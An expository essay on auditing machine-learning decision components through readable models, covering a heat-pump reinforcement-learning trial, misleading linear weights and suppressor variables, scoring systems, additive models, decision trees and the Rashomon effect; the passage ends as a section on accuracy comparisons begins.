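# Auditing learned controllers and decision components by building them from simple, readable models

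## Learned components, feedback loops and what an auditor needs to know

A machine learning model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs that a computer has fitted to data. Many models are used as *components*, meaning that they supply one decision or one number inside a larger system. For example, a bank's model turns an application into a credit score, and a building's model turns thermometer readings into a setting for the heat pump. An *audit* of a component examines it against stated requirements, with evidence that another person can check. One proposal for making audits easier is to build components from models that a person can read in full, such as a weighted sum with a few terms or a short decision tree.

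Some components change what they will measure next. A heat pump warms the room, the thermometer reading rises, and the next decision starts from the new reading. Engineers call this a *feedback loop*. It complicates an audit because the auditor cannot work out how warm the house will be from a list of the component's outputs alone.

### A heating controller and its loop

From 24 March to 5 April 2026, a neural network controlled the underfloor heating of an occupied house in Madrid. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*) trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the house. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and shifts towards the actions that score well.

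Every half hour the network receives the air temperature, humidity and desired temperature of each zone, the weather outside, the heat pump's water temperature and electricity use, and the time and date. These readings serve as an incomplete description of the *state*, the condition of the house at that moment. They omit the floor temperature, for instance, although a warm floor keeps heating a room after its valve has closed. The network's *action* is a water temperature between 25 and 45 °C and a position for each floor valve. A component that repeatedly maps the current state to an action is called a *controller*, or a *policy* in reinforcement learning.

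The *environment* is everything the controller acts on and measures: the house, heat pump, weather and residents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard formalism, in which a transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Nobody knows this function for a real house.

The score that guides training is the *reward*. In Madrid it was

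reward = −ω · λ_P · P / √(1 + C) − (1 − ω) · λ_C · C

where P is the heat pump's power in watts, C is the average number of degrees by which the zones lie outside their comfort limits, λ_P and λ_C bring the two terms to a similar scale, and ω, set to 0.75, is the importance of energy relative to comfort. The square root makes energy cheaper when people are uncomfortable: at C = 3 each watt costs half of what it costs at C = 0. An auditor who reads this formula learns what the designers wanted. What the network learned from it is a separate matter.

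*Closed-loop behaviour* is what controller and environment do together over time, and knowing the network's output for every possible input is not enough to predict it. In Madrid, the spring sun heated some rooms above their upper comfort limit while their valves were fully closed. Residents are part of the loop too. Someone who feels no quick response from the slow floor may adjust the thermostat several times in a row, although residents in this trial mostly kept their comfort limits constant. Occasionally a valve's relay lost its Wi-Fi connection, and the valve could stay where it was until the next half-hourly decision.

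### Two models small enough to read

Manjavacas and colleagues call the network's black-box nature a primary drawback. A much smaller model could do a crude version of the job, switching the heating on or off. The commonest form is a weighted sum,

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

followed by a threshold: heating on if the score is above zero, off otherwise. Each x is a *feature*, a quantity the model takes as input. Each w is a *weight*, the number by which the model multiplies that feature, and b is a constant. An invented example with three features:

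score = 42 − 2 × (room temperature in °C) − 0.2 × (outdoor temperature in °C) − 0.5 × (sunlight in hundreds of watts per square metre)

With the room at 20 °C, 5 °C outside and no sun, the score is 42 − 40 − 1 = 1, so the heating comes on. Sunlight of 400 watts per square metre lowers the score by 2, to −1, so the heating stays off.

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions. Here is one, equally invented, with three of them:

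- Is the room below 20.5 °C?
  - If yes: is sunlight above 300 watts per square metre? Yes, heating off. No, heating on.
  - If no: is it below 0 °C outside? Yes, heating on. No, heating off.

The tree agrees with the weighted sum on both cases above, but it has two bad faults that a reader can find by hand. On a sunny day it leaves the heating off in a room at 12 °C, and in frost it heats a room that is already at 27 °C. The weighted sum gets both of these cases right, because at ordinary values the room temperature outweighs the other inputs. But if the outdoor sensor breaks and reports −100 °C, the sum gains 20 points, which is enough to switch on the heating in the same room at 27 °C.

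In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) trained a neural network to choose among five power levels for a simulated heat pump, using the hour, the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the lower comfort limit. They then trained decision trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions to copy the network's decisions, a procedure called *distillation*.

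Such a tree counts as a readable component if it replaces the network in controlling the heat pump, because the auditor can then read the model that makes the decisions. If the network stays in control and the tree is used only to explain it, the auditor is reading a copy of the controller.

### What an auditor asks

An auditor wants to know which inputs matter, in which direction each one pushes the output, what the component does in unusual states, what changes after retraining, and what the loop does over time. Even the question about inputs is awkward to answer for a neural network. Manjavacas and colleagues applied SHAP, which divides each output of a model among its input features, to their network running in the simulated house. They found that indoor temperature, humidity and the time features had the most influence, that direct sunlight mattered more than outdoor temperature, and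 that wind hardly mattered.

The desired temperatures hardly mattered either, which the team attributes to these settings staying constant throughout that simulation. The ranking therefore doesn't show how the network would respond if a resident turned the thermostat up. With a weighted sum, the auditor could read the size and direction of the effect from the weight on that feature.

For unusual states, the team relied on tests. In an earlier simulated house, they worsened the insulation, windows and building materials. The controller kept the average comfort violation near 0.1 °C in most variants and at about 0.5 °C in the worst, but used more energy. These are decent results, but they cover only the variants the team chose to test, and the trial in the real house came too late in the season to include a cold week. With the small tree above, an auditor can find out what it does at 12 °C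 by reading it, without a cold-weather test.

The team had to retrain the network sooner than planned. Two readings that the simulation supplied, diffuse sunlight and the temperature of the water returning to the heat pump, were unavailable in the real house, so the team trained again without them. Then the humidity readings turned out wrong, partly because people took showers and left the bathroom door open, and the team rebuilt part of the simulation to match. The residents got a different network from the original, so an audit of the original would have given them little information about it.

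### Rudin's argument for models that are readable by construction

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that decisions with serious consequences for people should come from models that are readable from the start. She objects to keeping an opaque model and explaining it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, she reasons, it could replace the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases disagrees with it in the other 10%, and a person looking at one case cannot tell which group it belongs to.

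Even if a simple model matches the original's outputs, it may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. In the data, however, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only those two features, but outsiders cannot check because the tool is secret.

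The part about features seems to me the stronger half of the argument once the word "explanation" is kept to her meaning.

An explanation of a model doesn't have to be wrong, since it can be partial without being false. "The valves stay shut whenever the room is above 24 °C" could be exactly true of a neural network while leaving out nearly everything else about it. The mismatch between an explanation and the model can also be measured. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) add up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature and check how well the total reproduces the model's outputs on data the explanation never used. A good result would still not solve the COMPAS problem.

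Rudin argues that readable models do not generally predict much worse than less readable ones when the features are meaningful. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits this claim to noisy problems with tabular data and concedes that neural networks dominate in vision and language.

Rudin also acknowledges, as a weakness of trees, that a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. She counts this as an advantage, because it suggests that many equally accurate trees exist and an expert can choose the most sensible one. The drawback for an auditor is that each new tree needs a new audit, though comparing two short trees takes minutes.

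### What "interpretable" covers

Two years before Rudin's paper, Lipton (2016) challenged the assumption that linear models and trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he argued that "interpretability" covers several properties. *Simulatability* is how far a person can work out the model's output by hand from its input. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably reaches a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these properties, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

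Following one decision and grasping the whole model are two different kinds of simulatability. Each extra level in a full tree adds one question to every path and roughly doubles the number of questions in the tree. The 31-question tree for the heat pump takes five steps to follow. A full tree with twenty levels takes only twenty steps, but it contains over a million questions, more than anyone will read. A neural network with four inputs, three internal units and one output has only 19 adjustable numbers, and a patient person with a calculator can work through all of it. This is why Lipton holds that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

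The small network may still fail on decomposability, since its three internal units need not correspond to anything with a name. Linear models can also fail on decomposability. The Madrid controller receives the month as a sine and a cosine, which sensibly puts December next to January. A linear model with the same inputs would have a weight on the sine of the month, and few people could explain what that weight meant for the heating in March.

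Which half of simulatability matters depends on who needs the explanation. Rudin describes a lending model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, where a rejected applicant needs to see only the one that applied to her. That may be enough for the applicant, but an auditor looking for a fault like the cold room on a sunny day has to examine every path, including those no case has yet taken.

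Rudin and Lipton agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Like Lipton, Rudin says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, and most of the models she recommends are small, with features that people recognise. Lipton's argument rules out approving a component just because it belongs to the right family of models. An auditor learns very little from being told that a component is a decision tree without also being told how many questions it has and what they are about.

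### A weak claim and a strong one

The proposal to audit components by reading them combines a weak claim, that reading the model helps an audit, with a strong claim, that reading it is enough.

Lipton retells a medical case in which a model trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The records were accurate. These patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would get less of it, and the prediction would stop being true. A doctor could spot the strange effect of asthma in a readable model, but would need to know how the hospital treats patients to explain the effect and foresee the harm of acting on it. That information isn't in the model's weights.

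The weak claim is still a claim about people, and an experiment could show it to be false. It would be false if readers who could see the whole model found no more faults than readers who saw only its outputs.

The strong claim is hard to defend even for the simplest rule. If the three-feature weighted sum from above controls two houses, one with a fan heater and one with a thick heated floor, it stops the heating at the same readings in both. The room with the fan heater soon begins to cool, but the heated floor keeps giving off heat, and the temperature may climb well past the point where the rule switched off. A defender can answer that nobody meant the rule alone, and that an auditor would naturally read it together with a description of the house. That claim is more plausible, but it makes the audit depend heavily on the description, and even a detailed description can be incomplete,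 as when the Madrid team left the showers out of its simulation of one particular building.

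## What the weights of a linear rule say and where they mislead

A person chose the weights in the three-feature heating rule, so each one means what it appears to mean. Weights fitted to data are harder to interpret, even when there are only a few.

### A controller with nine numbers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, printed a linear controller for MountainCar, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A simulated car sits in a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so the car has to rock back and forth to gather speed. At every step the controller receives the car's position x and its velocity v, which is positive when the car moves right. It computes three scores and takes the action with the highest one:

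left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The paper compares several kinds of controller, and this one appears in it as an illustration of a linear rule with every operation written out. Whether the car reaches the top is a separate question, but anyone can work out what the controller does in a given state. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the score for right is 0.3815 + 0.1647 + 0.054, or about 0.60. Here are all three scores for that state and three others:

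| Position x | Velocity v | Left | No push | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | left |
| −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.39 | right |
| 0 | 0.06 | −1.27 | 0.73 | 0.55 | no push |

In the first two rows, the rule pushes the car in the direction it is moving. A child on a swing gains height in much the same way. That pattern fails in the last two rows, where a car drifting slowly to the left gets a push to the right, and a car moving fast to the right gets no push.

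An auditor doesn't have to find such exceptions by trial and error. Subtracting the score for left from the score for right gives

right − left = −1.732x + 39.067v − 0.521

and right beats left wherever this is positive. At x = −0.5 that means any velocity above about −0.009, which explains the third row. The same subtraction for no push and right shows that at x = 0 the controller stops pushing once the car moves right faster than about 0.048.

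### Differences and units

Subtraction is also the only safe way to read these weights, because the decision depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same amount to all three scores changes no decision. For example, adding 0.763x − 8.237v − 0.054 makes the score for right zero in every state and changes the weight on position in the no-push score from −0.205 to 0.558. A reader could conclude from the original weight that no push becomes less likely as the car moves further right, and from the new weight that it becomes more likely, although the two controllers are identical. Each conclusion is half right, because as x grows, the no-push score rises relative to the score for right and falls relative to the score for left.

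The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. In the difference between right and left, the weight on velocity is about 23 times the weight on position. But in the standard version of this exercise, velocity runs only from −0.07 to 0.07, while position runs from −1.2 to 0.6. Multiplying each weight by the range of its feature gives 39.067 × 0.14 = 5.5 for velocity and 1.732 × 1.8 = 3.1 for position, so velocity can shift the comparison less than twice as far as position can. If the programmer had recorded velocity in hundredths, its weight would have been 0.39 and position would have looked over four times as important, with every decision unchanged.

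A feature's full range is a crude measure of how much it varies if it rarely gets near its limits. An alternative is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. *VARSHAP* (2025), a paper on feature attribution, shows that if the features vary independently, each contributes its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the output. In a feedback loop, the controller partly determines the features' variance. A controller that rocks the car harder produces a wider spread of velocities, so velocity accounts for more of the variance in its scores even if the weights stay the same.

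### Features that move together

Suppose an old thermostat always heated a house's living room and bedroom together. Let x₁ be how many degrees the living room is below its target temperature, and x₂ the same for the bedroom. In every record, x₁ = x₂. An engineer uses the records to fit a new rule that switches on the heating when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero.

The weights (1, 0) and (5, −4) give the same output on every record, as does any other pair that adds up to 1. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one pair to another, and testing on more records from the same house could not distinguish them.

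Then the new controller takes over. It opens and closes the valves of the two rooms separately, which breaks the correlation that made the two rules look the same. One evening the living room is 2 degrees too cold and the bedroom 3 degrees too cold. With the weights (1, 0) the score is 2, so the heating comes on. With (5, −4) the score is 10 − 12 = −2, so the heating stays off, and a colder bedroom would lower the score further.

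Reading the model does help in this case. A test on the old records would have missed the fault, but an auditor who sees a weight of −4 on how cold the bedroom is should object at once.

Real features are rarely identical, so the data usually determine one best set of weights, even if only barely. Statisticians check for near-duplicate features with the variance inflation factor, which for two features with correlation r is 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.99 it is about 50, so each estimated weight has about 50 times the variance it would have with uncorrelated features.

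A low value doesn't guarantee that the signs are easy to read, though. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of how such models represent phrases, works through the reason. Its two predictors had an inflation factor of only 1.10, but the factor depends solely on how strongly the predictors correlate with each other. The sign of a weight also depends on how strongly each one correlates with the target. For two standardised features, the weight of the one with the weaker link to the target is

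(r_weak − r_strong × r) / (1 − r²)

where r_weak and r_strong are the features' correlations with the target. An inflation factor of 1.10 corresponds to r of about 0.30. If r_strong is 0.6 and r_weak is 0.1, the numerator is 0.1 − 0.18, so a feature that rises with the target gets a negative weight.

That weight is correct. It gives the change in the output when this feature rises and the other stays fixed, whereas the correlation of 0.1 describes what happens when both vary as they normally do.

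### A large weight on a feature that carries no signal

Suppose a thermometer sits in a box full of electronics. Its reading, x₁, is the room temperature plus some warming from the electronics, and a second sensor, x₂, measures only that warming. The best estimate of the room temperature is x₁ − x₂. The weights on the two sensors are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor's reading alone carries no information about the room temperature.

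Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*, which here means a feature that has no statistical association with the target but still improves the prediction when combined with other features. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that the older definitions of the term partly contradict each other.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain something was happening, as many of them did. In one of the paper's examples, the averages of two groups differ on the first measurement channel and are identical on the second, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone correlates 0.83 with the group, and the weighted sum of both correlates 0.92, so including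 the second channel helps even though it is uninformative on its own.

The team also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. One corner of the grid had a distractor but no signal, yet the classifiers put large weights there. Over the whole grid, the weights of an unregularised classifier correlated only 0.44 with the true map of the signal.

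As a remedy, Haufe and colleagues propose using the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which they call an *activation pattern*. For the rule x₁ − x₂, the output is the room temperature, which does not vary with the electronics' heat, so the second sensor gets a pattern value of zero. In the simulation, the patterns correlated with the true map at 0.96 or higher.

A distractor that makes up 60% of the data is a hard case, so the simulation shows how bad the problem can get, not how common it is. But the team found a similar gap in real recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A single source in the brain could explain the activation patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correlations for the weights were 0.27 to 0.56.

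Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, extended the simulation to methods that rank features by importance. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of small artificial images, at several signal strengths, and at the highest strength the classifiers were almost always right. Even then, the raw weights, SHAP (the method the Madrid team used) and most of the other methods marked a region that contained only a distractor as important. Methods that shuffle one feature and measure the drop in accuracy scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Activation patterns scored close to perfect. The paper concludes that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret, and it cites Rudin as someone who holds that view.

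Nor is the weight on the suppressor a sign of poor training. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the best possible linear rule for a simple case with one informative feature and one suppressor. Its weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. Unless c is zero, the best rule has to put some weight on the suppressor. A quieter suppressor gets a larger weight. With c = 0.8 and equal noise, its weight is −0.8 times that of the informative feature, and halving s₂ makes it −1.6 times. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, found that additive models, which replace each weight with a curve, mislead readers about suppressors too.

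### Two meanings of "important"

Wilming's tests count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This definition is reasonable for a brain researcher looking for the source of a signal, but less suitable for someone auditing a controller. If the sensor on the electronics fails and reports zero, the rule x₁ − x₂ will overestimate the room temperature by the heat of the electronics, and the heating may stay off in a cold room. The auditor needs to know that the controller depends on that sensor, and the weight of −1 shows how much.

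So the claimed refutation seems too broad. A linear model is still easy to interpret for someone who wants to know what it will do with a given input, but its weights can easily mislead someone who treats them as facts about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct for that. A doctor who sees the weight on age might conclude that age affects the risk of the disease, and someone checking the model for age discrimination might object to a correction that makes it more accurate.

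An auditor also can't tell from the weight alone whether a feature is a suppressor or a shortcut, which is a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the training data, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one kind. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about feature attribution in general. Checking whether the feature is associated with the target in the data partly separates the two, since a shortcut is and a pure suppressor is not.

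Activation patterns have the opposite weakness, since they can give a sizeable value to an input that the rule ignores. In the house where the two rooms were always equally cold, a controller with weights (1, 0) ignores the bedroom, but the bedroom gets the same pattern value as the living room. For the same reason, race could get a sizeable pattern value in COMPAS even if the tool never used it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses activation patterns but keeps only their sizes, because arbitrary factors such as class labels can influence the signs.

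An auditor therefore needs the weights to see how the controller uses a reading, and something like the patterns to see how that reading relates to the target.

### What helps, and what it cannot repair

*Standardising* the inputs means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights then no longer depend on the features' units, and each weight gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in its feature. That standard deviation comes from the training data, however, and a new controller may produce a different spread. Standardising also doesn't change the correlations between features.

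A more ambitious approach, called whitening, transforms the features so that they no longer correlate. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such procedures with 16 attribution methods. On small artificial images, several of the procedures made the explanations more accurate, but the gains varied a lot between methods and between models. They also analysed a simple case with one informative feature and one suppressor. Only one procedure reduced the suppressor's weight to zero, by replacing each feature with the part of it that could not be predicted from the other. This result does not hold for larger numbers of features, and the same procedure was among the least effective on the images. Whitening can also make the weights harder to read, since a weight may then belong to a blend of several sensors rather than to one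 thermometer.

*Sign constraints* bring in knowledge from outside the data. The engineer of the two-room controller could require both weights to be zero or positive, because a colder room should never be a reason to heat less. This rules out (5, −4), and the remaining pairs that fit the records all give a score between 2 and 3 on the evening when the rooms differ, so the heating comes on whichever pair the computer picks. The constraint guarantees that a colder room never reduces the heating, even in states that no record contains, and an auditor can confirm this by looking at the signs of the weights.

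Sign constraints allow both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second gives the living room no weight. They can also make the rule worse if the engineer is wrong about a feature. Forbidding a negative weight on the thermometer in the box would have ruled out x₁ − x₂, which has no error. If the true signal and the noise have equal variance, the best rule still allowed is x₁/2, and its mean squared error is half the variance of the signal.

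When a controller compares several scores, the constraint has to apply to the differences between them. In the MountainCar controller, the velocity weight in the push-right score is positive, but the velocity weight in the no-push score is larger, so a fast enough car still gets no push.

*Regularisation* penalises large weights during training. In the two-room example, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights leads to the sensible choice of (0.5, 0.5), which gives a score of 2.5 on the evening in question. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights also rules out (5, −4), but it is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and everything in between. This penalty is popular because it sets many weights to exactly zero and so produces short models. However, a feature with zero weight isn't necessarily irrelevant, because a near-duplicate may have taken its place.

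Both penalties depend on the units of the features. A feature with small values, like the car's velocity, needs a large weight to have much effect, so it is penalised heavily unless the inputs are standardised first.

Regularisation does not remove suppressors either. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, an absolute-value penalty raised the correlation between the weights and the true map from 0.44 to 0.65, and a squared penalty raised it to 0.76. Both values were still well below the correlation for the activation patterns, and large weights remained in the corner with no signal.

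The last remedy is to *refit the model many times*, each time on a different random sample of the records, and see how much each weight changes. Weights that the data barely determine will vary a lot between fits. When two features are nearly identical, their individual weights may vary widely while their sum hardly changes, so the auditor can trust the sum but not the individual weights.

A weight can be steady across datasets and still mislead. The misleading weights in Haufe's simulation were highly stable over the 100 datasets because the best rule needed them every time. Regularisation can make the problem harder to notice by hiding instability in the weights. With the squared penalty, every refit on the records from the two-room house would give the two rooms equal weights, and an auditor could easily mistake this agreement for evidence about the bedroom, although it comes entirely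 from the penalty.

All the refits also use records from the old loop. If earlier decisions distorted those records, as the treatment of asthma patients did in Lipton's example, every refit will be distorted too. Resampling also can't produce an evening when the bedroom was colder than the living room if none occurred under the old thermostat. To find out how to weight each room, the engineer has to collect new records in which the rooms' temperatures differ, such as by keeping the bedroom valve shut for a few days.

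## Scoring systems, additive models and trees, and what they cost in accuracy

Regularisation can shorten a linear rule, but it leaves weights such as 0.83, which are hard to add up by hand at a hospital bedside. A *scoring system* is a weighted sum with few features and small whole-number weights, or points. Doctors and courts have used scoring systems for about a century, mostly with points set by expert judgement or by rounding fitted weights.

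### Choosing the points from data

SLIM, a method that Ustun and Rudin published in 2016, lets a computer choose the features and the points together. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write out its objective, which is to minimise

share of cases classified wrongly + λ × (number of non-zero weights) + ε × (sum of the absolute weights)

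where every weight must come from a fixed set of whole numbers. λ is the price of a feature. At λ = 0.01, an extra feature has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth including. ε is tiny and only breaks ties. Points of 2 and 4 with a threshold of 6 make the same decisions as points of 1 and 2 with a threshold of 3, and the last term favours the smaller numbers.

SLIM's cards give only yes-or-no predictions. RiskSLIM produces probabilities by minimizing the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), instead of the share of errors, where y is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. This loss penalizes a wrong prediction more when the prediction is more confident.

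To find the best card, RiskSLIM splits the possible cards into regions, for example those that give a feature at most 2 points and those that give it at least 3. For each region, it solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractional points, which shows how good any card in that region could be. It then discards every region that cannot beat the best card found so far. If the search finishes, no better card exists for that objective, but often it doesn't finish. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per card, and on the COMPAS data it ran out of time whenever the card could have more than two features.

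Liu and colleagues' own method, FasterRisk, runs in minutes but doesn't prove that its model is optimal. It adds features one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step, with decimal weights between −5 and 5. It then swaps single features to collect other models that are nearly as good, and converts each model's weights to whole numbers. Rounding them directly can lose much of their proportions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions. FasterRisk tries about 20 multipliers and divides the points by the chosen one when converting them to probabilities.

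One of its cards estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, for patients who have been referred for a biopsy:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

A 62-year-old with an oval, circumscribed lesion scores −2 − 5 + 3 = −4. The conversion is

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score + w₀) / m))

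and the risks printed with the card correspond to w₀ = −2 and m of about 3.28, so her risk is 13.8%. Without the circumscribed margin she would score 1, or 42.4%. The card's AUC on test data is 0.853. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A reader can also see that the card is crude. It adds three points on a patient's sixtieth birthday, which multiplies her predicted odds of cancer by exp(3/3.28), or about 2.5.

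### Additive models

A *generalized additive model* can avoid such jumps. It replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A weighted sum is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. Some additive models also have pairwise terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader can view as a heat map with one feature on each axis. Thirty features make 435 pairs, so programs usually keep only a few pairs.

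The best-known version is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), from Microsoft Research. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how it learns. The program starts from a constant and computes the errors. It fits a very small tree to those errors using only the first feature, adds a small fraction of that tree to the model and recomputes the errors. It does the same with each remaining feature in turn, and repeats this cycle for up to ten thousand rounds. Because each step is small, the order of the features hardly matters. A tree that uses only one feature is a step function of that feature, so after training the program can add up all the trees for outdoor temperature, say, and store them as a single curve with many small steps.

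The plotted curves and any pairwise maps make up the whole model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that they also explain each prediction exactly, because the score is the sum of the values read off them. For a neural network, SHAP has to estimate such a breakdown.

An engineer can edit the model just as directly. Suppose a model of heating demand has a dip at −5 °C because a meter failed during the only cold week on record. The engineer can raise that part of the curve by hand, and the score changes by exactly that amount for every case at −5 °C and for no others. But the program fitted the other curves with the dip in place, so some of them may have adjusted to it. In the pneumonia model that Lipton describes, an editor could set the asthma term to zero, but a feature for asthma medication might carry the same pattern. Suppressors can also distort curves, as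 they do weights, so a strange shape isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Rule lists and trees

A *rule list* is a series of conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that holds decides. The heating tree from earlier left a room at 12 °C unheated on a sunny day. This list does better:

- If the room is below 17 °C, heating on.
- Otherwise, if sunlight is above 300 watts per square metre, heating off.
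- Otherwise, if the room is below 20.5 °C, heating on.
- Otherwise, heating off.

Swapping the first two rules brings the fault back. Each rule applies only when none of the earlier ones do, so the tenth rule is much harder to understand than the first.

CORELS, a search method from 2018, finds the best order for a set of candidate rules. It builds lists from the top and uses the fact that later rules cannot undo the errors of earlier ones. Suppose a list's penalty is its number of errors plus 10 for each rule, and the best list so far has three rules and makes 100 errors, for a penalty of 130. A list that starts with two rules and has already made 120 errors has a penalty of 140, so CORELS can discard every list that begins that way. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is limited to problems with few features, as Vidal and Ferry note.

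Most programs for decision trees are *greedy*: they pick the single question that helps most, then repeat this in each branch. Imagine an alarm that should sound when exactly one of two sensors is triggered. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing one sensor's reading doesn't change the chance of an alarm, so a greedy program sees no reason to ask about either. A tree with three questions would be right every time. (No weighted sum can get this right, and neither can an additive model without a pairwise term.)

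Methods such as GOSDT find an optimal tree. They try each question at the top, then find the best subtree for each of the two groups of cases it creates. The best subtree for a group doesn't depend on which earlier questions produced the group, so the program can store the subtree and reuse it. SPLIT, a faster method from 2025, uses exact search near the top of the tree and greedy search near the bottom.

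Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compared methods on 79 classification datasets, found that neither kind was clearly better. Vidal and Ferry concede that a single tree of either kind is rarely competitive on complex tasks.

A more accurate tree is usually deeper, which makes it harder to read. Some simple rules need many leaves, the end points at which a tree gives its answer. "At least three of these five conditions hold" is one line on a scorecard, but as a tree it takes 20 leaves, and "at least five of nine" takes 252. The same questions recur throughout such a tree, and a reader would struggle to recognise the rule behind them. More leaves also leave fewer training records for each one. With 1,000 records and 252 leaves, the average leaf has about four.

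### Why a simple model might lose nothing

The case for simple models relies on the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that, for many datasets, a large number of quite different models predict almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* for a dataset contains every model of a given kind whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest achievable loss. The argument is that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read, and they can choose that model while giving up almost no accuracy.

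The argument is plausible when outcomes are noisy, as they are in the problems Rudin limits her claim to. If 30% of borrowers with identical records default, no model can predict from those records which ones will, and a complex model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple one.

The argument is still only about what is likely. The alarm with two sensors has countless perfect models, including neural networks, but none is a weighted sum. Much also depends on ε. Before rounding, FasterRisk normally accepts alternatives whose loss is up to 30% higher than its best model's, which is generous. The search methods matter because someone still has to find the simple model.

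The effect also complicates auditing, because similarly accurate cards can give the same patient different risks. From the same breast lesion data, Liu and colleagues obtained a second card that drops the oval shape and gives one point for being 45 or over. Its test AUC is 0.859, practically the same as the first card's. For a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion whose margin is neither circumscribed nor spiculated, the first card gives a risk of 22.8% and the second gives 34.6%. Both cards are easy to read, but an auditor can't tell from reading them which number she should be given. However, an auditor who objects to a feature can ask for an equally good card without it.

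### Comparisons on tables

The simplest way to test the claim is to fit both kinds of model and compare their accuracy. The readable model is usually compared with an ensemble such as XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, which adds up hundreds of trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

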